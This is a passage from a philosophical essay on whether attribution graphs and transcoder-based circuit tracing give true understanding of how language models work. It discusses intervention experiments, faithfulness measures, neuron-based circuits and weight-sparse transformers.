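| Grouping | True only if the members act alike here | Acceptable if they nearly do | Useful if their differences don't bear on the question |
| Wrong labels | False | Acceptable only if nearly right | Unacceptable if they point to the wrong pattern |

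The three views differ less than one might expect. Most of the deliberate departures are omissions, which strict factivists accept as long as readers don't take a missing arrow to mean that there is no effect. On all three views, a graph that skips a step fails as an account of how the network reached its answer. A quasi-factivist of Greco's sort can't defend the graph by judging it true enough, because it isn't true enough to answer that question.

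The accounts differ most clearly on merged amplification. The graph shows one step where the network takes several, so a strict factivist who reads it literally has to call it false. Elgin could say that it exemplifies what the steps have in common. Strevens, though a factivist, could also accept it by reading the single arrow as a claim that the extra steps make no difference. That claim may well be true of the seven Copenhagen features in the capital-city analogy, which all carry the same information, but it would be false of the step from Copenhagen to Denmark, if the network takes that step. The cross-layer graph draws the same kind of arrow whichever of these steps it omits.

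De Regt and Gijsbers might accept skipped steps more readily than Elgin or Potochnik, because they require only that a theory be effective. The lookup account of the Boolean network predicts the right answer for every input, so it might count as effective for someone who never asks about the intermediate values.

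## Can experiments on the network itself make up for a false surrogate?

Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph produced by circuit tracing as a hypothesis about the original network, which they test by changing the network's internal states and observing the effects. If the tests confirm the hypothesis, a factivist has less to worry about, because researchers used the false surrogate only to form an idea that they then confirmed by other means. How much less depends on how much of the graph the experiments can confirm.

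### Replacing Texas with California

To intervene, researchers run the original network on the prompt and change the MLP outputs at chosen layers by adding or subtracting a feature's contribution there. The network's original MLPs in all later layers then respond to the altered residual stream.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups and labels for the Dallas prompt before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. They first inhibited one group at a time. When they inhibited "Dallas", the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the network output other state capitals. When they inhibited "capital", the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features weakened, while "Texas" stayed much the same. When they inhibited "say a capital", the network completed the sentence with something other than a capital. These results fit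 the two routes in the graph.

For the main experiment, the researchers needed features for a different state, so they traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They found a matching graph, in which "California" features lead to "say Sacramento". When they went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the network answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, but some places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the steps that handle states.

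A swap is better evidence than an inhibition. Damaging a network can change its answer in many ways, but few kinds of damage would make it name the capital of one particular state. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, found this contrast in thousands of swaps on Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, using features they had grouped and labelled automatically. As a control, they repeated each swap with the same number of random features from the same layers but outside the labelled groups. In three of their four subject areas, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer.

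| Question | Pairs | Redirected by labelled features | Redirected by random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a given city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a given product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a given picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Using the most influential features in each graph instead, regardless of their labels, redirected only 4.2% of the state pairs, so the labels evidently carry information about what the features do in the network.

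The 72.8% success rate is weaker evidence that the network works out the state first. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features for the city, the state and the capital, searched for a better strength if the default failed, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked. They ran a similar search for the random features, so the search doesn't explain the gap between the two success rates. But some successes may come from activating features for the new capital, which could change the answer whether or not the network normally works out the state first. The California swap is more informative because it inserted features for the state.

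### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the network to pick the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

They tested this by suppressing both features and activating one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the final word only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" alone also changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the network end its line with that word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the lines they print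 as a success ends in "hare", which suggests that "rabbit" may be too narrow a label. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the network doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some plans.

Hanna and Ameisen ask what it would take for a network to have a plan. They set two conditions, both causal:

1. **Forward planning.** The network has an internal representation of a later word or concept, and this causes it to produce that word or concept when the time comes.
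2. **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the network to write a context that leads up to the word.

When a network processes "The capital of Texas", it may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin" later. This would meet only the first condition, because the network has to output "is" before "Austin", and it can do that without representing the capital.

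Their simplest test uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". On prompts that Qwen-3 models completed correctly with "an", switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. On prompts they got wrong, multiplying the activations of these features by five made "an" much more likely. Both changes had little effect when the right answer was "a", which the models favour anyway.

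The interventions might have worked only because the "accountant" features add directly to the score for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated them with all the other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. The effects became much weaker, so these features must work largely through others, such as those that promote "a" or "an". In the California swap, the inserted features might likewise add directly to the score for "Sacramento", and a similar control would help to settle whether they do.

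Rhyming gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line and activated features for another rhyme. The largest model they tested, with 14 billion parameters, then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time; without intervention, it rhymes about 60% of the time. But it was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the words it had written under the intervention than from its original words. The Qwen models therefore showed forward planning in couplets but little sign of backward planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a different model, so this doesn't contradict the findings for it. But because these experiments can produce evidence against an attractive hypothesis, their positive results are more credible.

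### Which predictions could have failed

Some predictions from a graph are bound to succeed. The network has no "Texas" unit to measure, so researchers calculate the "Texas" feature's activation by applying the transcoder's encoder to the network's residual stream. Suppose the feature's input is 5, of which 3 comes directly from what "Dallas" writes to the stream. If researchers subtract what "Dallas" writes, the input falls to 2 by arithmetic, and it would do so even if the network had no parts corresponding to either feature.

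Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are almost certain to confirm direct effects like this one. Indirect effects are the real test. Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a certain word. If researchers suppress A, they learn little from the fall in B. They learn more from what happens to C and to the word, because that depends on how the network's own MLPs respond. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the network's output.

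The tests are also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features and check only whether other groups and the output move in the expected direction. They typically try the intervention at several layers and use the layer with the largest effect. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they can't detect effects that depend on redirecting attention. Birardi and Paulo let attention respond to the intervention, which makes their successes somewhat stronger evidence.

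The strength of the interventions is another concern. Setting a group of features to zero often doesn't change the network's answer, so researchers set the features to negative multiples of their usual values or insert new features at well above their typical activation. Ameisen and colleagues think this is necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. That is plausible, but a strong enough intervention may put the network in a state it never enters in normal use, and its response may then reveal little about how it normally works.

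The addition study shows how much a coarse test can miss. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the network answered 91. Both results fit the prediction that the last digit would change, but only the first fits the more specific account.

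### How closely the graph and the network agree

Ameisen and colleagues also ran systematic tests, which don't depend on picking an interesting case. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much the downstream features changed in the original network. Features with a stronger influence on others in the graph tended to have stronger effects in the network. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.72, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated.

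This is good evidence that graphs are informative, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether the predicted effect sizes are right. The comparison also leaves out whether each effect is positive or negative, and the nearly guaranteed direct effects presumably raise the correlation.

A stricter test compares the local replacement model with the network as a whole. The researchers make the same change in both and follow its consequences through the later layers. Let $u$ be the resulting change in the network's residual stream at some layer, and $v$ the change in the local replacement model's. Two measures of agreement are

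$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad E = \frac{\|u - v\|^2}{\|u\|^2}$$

The cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two changes, while the normalized error $E$ also depends on their sizes. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. These figures are consistent with $u$ and $v$ having the same length, since $E$ would then equal $2(1 - \cos(u,v))$, which is 0.4 when the cosine is 0.8. As a rough picture, the local replacement model gets the size of the change about right but the direction wrong by about 37 degrees.

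From layer to layer, the predicted change gets gradually less accurate in direction, and its size can become very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization causes the errors in size, because the network rescales its vectors after a change and the local replacement model can't. The error terms may contribute too, since they stay constant when the true remainder would change. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and noticeably worse on size. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities and a lower error one layer after the change, but in the largest ones the error then grew a little faster.

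These results seem hard to reconcile with the success of the Dallas experiment, in which the effects had to pass through many layers. Part of the difference is probably that the individual experiments are coarse. Researchers who intervene strongly at the most responsive layer and look only for one particular new answer can succeed even if the local replacement model would get most of the details wrong. So the experiments can support the claim that the network's answer depends on a representation of the state, but they give little reason to trust the exact weight of an arrow or a chain of small effects across ten layers.

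### Comparison with a mechanism already known

Researchers can also check a transcoder against a mechanism that others have found without one. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien worked out much of how GPT-2 completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the network has to choose a number greater than 11. They found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

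The interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares the transcoder's features with these neurons, without any new interventions on the network. For each feature, the researchers calculated how strongly it promotes each possible final year, given each possible starting year.

The match was partial. Several influential features promote later years, as the task requires. But one of them promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it can promote 62 even when the war began in 90. Another affects the answer only when the starting year is 11. A third promotes small numbers, which works against the task, and a fourth promotes even numbers after odd ones. Goodfire remarks that the narrowest features look more like special-case lookups than the neurons do.

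We would expect lookups if the transcoder had learned shortcuts like those in the Boolean network. But the lookups may also result from the choice of features, since Goodfire selected them all from the graph for a single prompt, and averaging over many prompts might have given a cleaner picture. The calculation also treats each feature in isolation, and it was designed for neurons, which write to the residual stream only once. Even so, someone who had only these features would probably have recognised that the network was comparing years, but would have formed a messier idea of how.

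### The features belong to the transcoder

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare the replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse that biologists study to learn about people. In both cases, researchers study a convenient substitute and assume that it resembles the real target. People often question this assumption but seldom test it.

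Šekrst and Geld treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard. The original network produces the answer "Sacramento", so the experiment is partly independent of the substitute. If the substitute had misrepresented the computation, the effects researchers predicted from it would tend not to appear. But Šekrst and Geld conclude that intervention leaves the problem "reduced and not removed", because the features researchers manipulate still come from the transcoder.

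The comparison with model organisms is in one way too pessimistic. Biologists often study mice because they can't do the decisive experiment on people, while interpretability researchers can experiment on the original network as often as they like and use the substitute mainly to decide which experiments to try. But the point about whose features they manipulate is serious, as the Boolean network shows.

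Suppose a researcher has only the lookup transcoder for that network. On the input $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$, $d=1$, a single feature supplies the intermediate values $e=1$ and $h=1$ as well as the final answer, $i=1$. She predicts that the answer will become false if she suppresses this feature. To test this, she subtracts what the feature writes to the first MLP's output in the real network. This sets $e$ and $h$ to 0, so the second MLP computes

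$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(0 + 0 + 0 + 0 - 1) = 0$$

The answer becomes false, as she predicted. Her experiment on the network itself has confirmed an account that gets the mechanism wrong.

Removing $e$ alone would have exposed the mistake, but the transcoder has no feature for $e$ alone, so her graph would give her no reason to try that experiment. She could still have caught the error by making a more exact prediction. According to the lookup account, the feature writes the final answer directly to the second MLP's output, so removing only what the feature writes to the first MLP's output should leave the answer true. But removing it makes the network's answer false. A researcher who tests only whether suppressing the feature changes the answer will miss the error.

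### From the graph to the network

Oh and Jin make a related argument about scientists who train a model on a phenomenon, explain the model, and then draw conclusions about the phenomenon. The scientists can check that the model is reliable, meaning that its predictions match what happens, and that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the model. Neither check examines how the phenomenon works, so even if both results were perfect, the model could reach the right predictions by a different process from the one that produces the phenomenon. Oh and Jin conclude that improving reliability or faithfulness cannot by itself justify a claim about the phenomenon's structure.

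To adapt the argument, let the original network take the place of the phenomenon:

$$\text{original network} \;\leftarrow\; \text{replacement model} \;\leftarrow\; \text{attribution graph}$$

Each arrow points from a representation to what it represents. On a single prompt, both links can be exact before pruning, apart from the labels, even if the network doesn't work as the graph shows. In the Boolean network, for example, the transcoder matched the output of every MLP but used the wrong mechanism.

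Oh and Jin allow that evidence from outside the chain can supply what is missing. They mention independent theory, systems whose structure is already known, hypotheses with earlier support, and interventions on the phenomenon. Such interventions can be slow, unethical or impossible when the phenomenon is a disease or the climate. With a language model, researchers can record any internal state, change it, and rerun the same prompt with everything before the change left the same, so they are unusually well placed to get the missing evidence.

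So the argument holds for the inference from graph to network, but not for circuit tracing as a whole. A researcher makes the mistake Oh and Jin describe if she infers that the network used Texas as an intermediate step from the graph's fit to the replacement model and the replacement model's fit to the network. She avoids it if she bases the claim on the California swap, because she then uses the graph only to choose the experiment, and the experiment's result justifies the claim.

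### How-possibly and how-actually

Oh and Jin, crediting Sullivan, distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe how something could have come about, from how-actually explanations, which describe how it did. Before anyone intervenes, a graph offers at most a how-possibly explanation of the network's answer. Experiments can then turn parts of it into how-actually explanations, one claim at a time.

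The best candidate is the claim that, on the Dallas prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku internally represents which US state is in question, and that its answer depends on this representation. There is similar support for the claims that Haiku represents a rhyme at the line break in some poems, and that Qwen-3 models use a representation of the coming noun to choose "an". All three claims identify something that contributes to the output, without implying that it is the only cause or that the transcoder's features are the network's own units. A strict factivist can therefore accept them even if much of the surrounding graph is false.

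Other claims about the same prompts remain how-possibly explanations. The California swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut from "Dallas", because a strong enough push could override the shortcut. It also doesn't show how many steps the network takes to get from the city to the state. The labels of individual features are uncertain where researchers have tested only the group, as are most of the arrows that no one has tested separately.

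A confirmed explanation of one prompt doesn't automatically extend to others, either. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts but not how common it is. The Dallas result is a good reason to suspect that the network also uses the state as an intermediate step when it names the capital for a city in Ohio, but this remains a how-possibly explanation until someone does the corresponding swap.

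## Does a more accurate replacement model give more understanding?

Experiments can confirm a few claims from each graph, but most of the graph stays untested, so researchers also want the graph itself to be more accurate. Philosophers disagree about how that would affect understanding. Sullivan and Khalifa think falsehoods contribute only convenience, so people should lose no insight when a better model removes those falsehoods, as long as they can still follow the model. Elgin thinks a more accurate model can give less understanding, because detail hides patterns.

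The engineering record can only partly test these views, because factivists don't claim that accuracy is enough for understanding. A person also has to grasp the truths in question. A network's weights describe it perfectly, for example, but give people little understanding of it. So if an accurate model is harder to use, that is not by itself evidence against factivism. Factivists would have trouble explaining a case where people understood less because a falsehood was removed, and not just because there was more to read.

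### Larger transcoders have narrower features

As Ameisen and colleagues enlarged their cross-layer transcoders, the reconstruction error fell and the features scored better on two automated measures of readability. But the features also tended to become less general. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

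Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related problem called feature absorption, specific features take over some of the cases that a general feature should cover. The general feature may then stand for something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

Splitting a feature can make a transcoder more accurate. Suppose an MLP writes the vector (1, 0.2) when "during" introduces a historical period and (1, −0.2) when it introduces an event. A small transcoder might use one feature that writes (1, 0) in both contexts, with a squared error of 0.04 each time. A larger transcoder can have a separate feature for each context and make no error. Only one feature is active at a time in either case, so the sparsity penalty hardly changes.

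Elgin could say that the single feature is slightly wrong in both contexts but shows what they have in common. A strict factivist can reply that the network writes roughly (1, 0) in both contexts, which is simple and true. The narrow features may not be more accurate in the way that matters. If the network has a single unit for outputting "during", a graph with two features represents the vectors correctly but wrongly splits that unit in two. Reconstruction error can't reveal this mistake, and the larger transcoders were slightly worse at predicting the effects of interventions.

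Ameisen and colleagues restore the generality by hand when they group related features into supernodes, which is laborious and probably loses information. They suggest that transcoders may need features at several levels of generality, since researchers want different levels for different questions.

### Shorter graphs

Pruning also trades accuracy for readability. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for the invented security group's acronym at four thresholds, counting whatever they removed as error:

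| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node. Cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers the score by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. A reader can probably keep 27 nodes in mind, but a graph that small leaves about 40% of the input to its important nodes unexplained.

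This trade-off does little to distinguish Elgin's view from strict factivism, because pruning only leaves things out. The pruning method ranks nodes by their influence on the output, but a node with little influence may still be central to a particular question about the network's steps. A quasi-factivist who calls the first hundred or so pruned nodes peripheral may therefore be wrong for some questions.

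### Tracing the network's own neurons

Researchers can avoid a transcoder's errors by building graphs from the model's own neurons instead. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with the strongest neurons and found that they did worse than transcoder features on every measure. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, got much better results from neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

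Some previous comparisons had used the MLP's output vector, in which the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before that step, which made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. They also used a different method, RelP, to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output.

Their main test was grammatical agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They kept a small set of neurons, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured how much of the network's preference for the right verb survived:

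$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. $M$ is the whole network, $C$ is the network with only the circuit left intact, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every unit set to its average. If the three differences are 4, 3.8 and 0, then $F$ is 0.95. About 200 neurons gave an $F$ close to 1, so the neuron circuits were about as small and effective as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues didn't compare the neuron circuits with transcoders. $F$ also measures only the output, so a high value doesn't establish mechanistic faithfulness.

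They also traced a version of the Dallas question. RelP picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the network named other state capitals. Changing any group except "state" changed the network's top answer. Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku are different networks, so this doesn't confirm the Haiku graph, but it suggests that the route through the state isn't just an artifact of using a transcoder.

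A factivist should welcome a circuit made of parts that certainly exist. The circuit has no error nodes, and none of its features can be an artefact of a transcoder's training. But the arrows still come from a simplified version of the network. RelP freezes attention and normalization, and it simplifies the neurons, which in Llama multiply two numbers computed from the same input. Suppose a neuron computes $x^2$ by multiplying $x$ by itself, and $x$ is 2. The slope there is 4, and multiplying it by $x$ would credit the input with 8 when the output is only 4. RelP halves the slope to 2 so that the credit matches the output. If $x$ then rises to 3, the simplified neuron gives 6 and the real one gives 9. Someone who uses the arrows to predict the effect of a change can therefore still be wrong.

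The graph is also harder to read. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, according to its automatic description, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They made theirs readable by leaving out more than 90% of the neurons that RelP selected.

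In *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the same team later automated the grouping and labelling. One language model writes a label for each group, and another uses the label to predict which input words the group depends on and which outputs it promotes. On the state-capital task, human and automatic labels did about equally well on inputs, with average correlations of about 0.78 and 0.77 between predicted and actual values. On outputs, the automatic labels did better, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. These scores measure how useful a label is to a language model, which may not match how much a person learns from it.

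### Which features belong to the network?

Neurons and transcoders are overlapping choices, because many transcoder features closely match a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. They found that these neuron features are a minority but are active unusually often. In one transcoder two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 8.9% of the features and 63.8% of feature activations. They were much less common in the early layers.

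Neuron features also account for nearly all of the agreement between the transcoder's slopes and the MLP's. A case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. Other researchers had found that 28 neurons in one layer do much of the network's addition. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching these neurons in three transcoders, and removing the features' contributions cut the network's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features also seemed related to addition but had no comparable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard these as artefacts of training.

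They then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. If a feature reflects something in the network, it should appear in both runs.

| Features in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features | Share of activations from features found in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

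About 30% of the features recurred in the smallest transcoder, but only about 2% did in the largest. Most of the features that a wider transcoder adds therefore seem to depend on chance in training, which counts against the idea that scale alone will uncover the network's true parts.

But this result depends on the type of transcoder. The transcoders in the table keep a fixed number of features active. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with the JumpReLU function, which Ameisen and colleagues also use, about 67,000 of 262,000 features recurred across runs, although there were only about 13,000 neuron features. They don't know what the other recurring features represent. Some may capture computations spread over many neurons, but both runs could also have learned the same shortcut.

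Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from neurons. At each token they kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. On its own this worked badly. They then trained a linear correction for each layer:

$$\hat y = W y + b$$

where $y$ is what the remaining neurons write and $\hat y$ is what the replacement model uses instead. With this correction, the model's output probabilities were closer to the original network's than those of the transcoder-based models were. Yet its reconstructions of the MLP outputs were considerably worse.

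So one replacement model can predict the network's output more accurately than another but its internal activations less accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the network's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was partly fitted to the network's final output probabilities, whereas transcoders are usually trained only to match the MLPs.

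Transcoders did better in other ways. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular word pairs, such as "social security". In one of the Gemma transcoders, the feature they selected for a pair had that pair in its strongest example 75.6% of the time, while single neurons almost never did. At the sparsity levels researchers normally use, graphs built from Google's transcoders also had higher replacement scores than graphs built from the most active neurons. Keeping every neuron would raise the score to 1, but the graph would be unreadable because Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons in each layer.

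For a strict factivist, the most useful result is that researchers can partly sort features by whether they match parts of the network. A neuron feature corresponds to something that exists in the network whether or not anyone trains a transcoder. The network also contains the information behind a feature for "social security", since a classifier that reads several neurons can detect such word pairs very reliably, but the network may have no unit for it. Someone who takes that feature for one of the network's own parts may believe something false.

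A quasi-factivist might call the reconstruction errors peripheral because they leave the outputs intact. That seems reasonable if the question is what the network will output next, but the errors may still matter to how the network computes that output.

Non-factivists can point to the features for "red" in Gemma, which make a few polysemantic neurons much easier to understand, even if the network doesn't treat "red" as a unit. But it isn't clear that this understanding comes from a falsehood. "These neurons are active together when the text is about red" may be true, and a factivist can accept it without believing that the network contains a "red" feature.

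### Networks trained to be readable

Some researchers change the network instead of the replacement model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

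One circuit chooses the quotation mark that closes a string in a program. An early MLP has one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, so the network closes with the same kind of mark. The complete diagram has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

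Another circuit controls whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. A longer list should dilute this average. For example, two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Long nested lists caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar ability.

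This is good evidence that knowing a network's true mechanism is valuable. The researchers worked out from the steps alone that the network would fail on inputs they had not yet tried. An account that only matched the network's usual answers would have given them no reason to expect the failure.

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary networks of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers have therefore started training sparse networks to mirror existing ordinary ones, with learned maps between the two. But a sparse network trained this way is itself a substitute, so it is still an open question whether it works like the original.

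Sparsity also does not make every part of a network readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short rule for when each of a sample of weights matters. They tested each rule on new text by removing the weight first everywhere the rule did not apply, then only where it did. Reliable rules existed for about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse networks, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. The sparse networks did much better, but most of their nonzero weights still had no reliable rule, and a rule for when a weight matters does not fully explain what the weight does.

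### A readable circuit can still be wrong

Gao and colleagues find their circuits by pruning the network until only the parts needed for a task remain. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced their main results and then checked whether the pruned circuits work like the full network.

Drori used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him" because it refers to Leo. In every sentence used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by finding the gender of the first name, or by finding the gender of the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both names had the same gender, the full network still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on the second method. But many of the pruned circuits got these sentences almost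 completely wrong.

Pruning even produced a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the network had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. In other cases, a node's role in the pruned circuit differed from its role in the full network.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Part of the problem may be that Drori set the removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful because the method for pruning them doesn't search directly for whatever gives the right output, but thinks someone should check this.

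The pruned circuits that Drori studied in detail looked easy to read, but a person could follow every step of a faulty circuit and still be wrong about why the network chose "him". De Regt and Gijsbers could say that the circuit fails by their standard too, since it makes bad predictions about sentences with two men or two women. But someone who had tested it only on the original sentences would have had good reason to think it effective.

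### Testing what people understand

None of these studies measured how well people understand a network. Ameisen and colleagues used language models to score how readable their features were, *ADAG* used them to score its labels, and Shabalin and Piotrowski state that they ran no systematic human evaluation. The results therefore show which replacement models are more accurate in various respects and which are probably easier to read, but not which ones give readers more understanding.

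Researchers in other parts of explainable AI do test people. In *CoAX* (2026), 335 participants tried to predict an AI system's decisions about data such as wine quality and income, with and without explanations. A similar test for circuit tracing would have to ask about internal steps as well as outputs. Researchers could give one group a cross-layer graph that merges repeated amplification and another group a more accurate per-layer graph with the same number of nodes. They could then ask both what the original network would do if someone switched off a particular step.

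If the first group did better, Elgin would have some support, since the difference couldn't come from the amount of reading. A factivist would want a third group, given the same merged graph with a note that each arrow may stand for several steps. If that group did just as well, the simplification would have helped without anyone needing to believe anything false.
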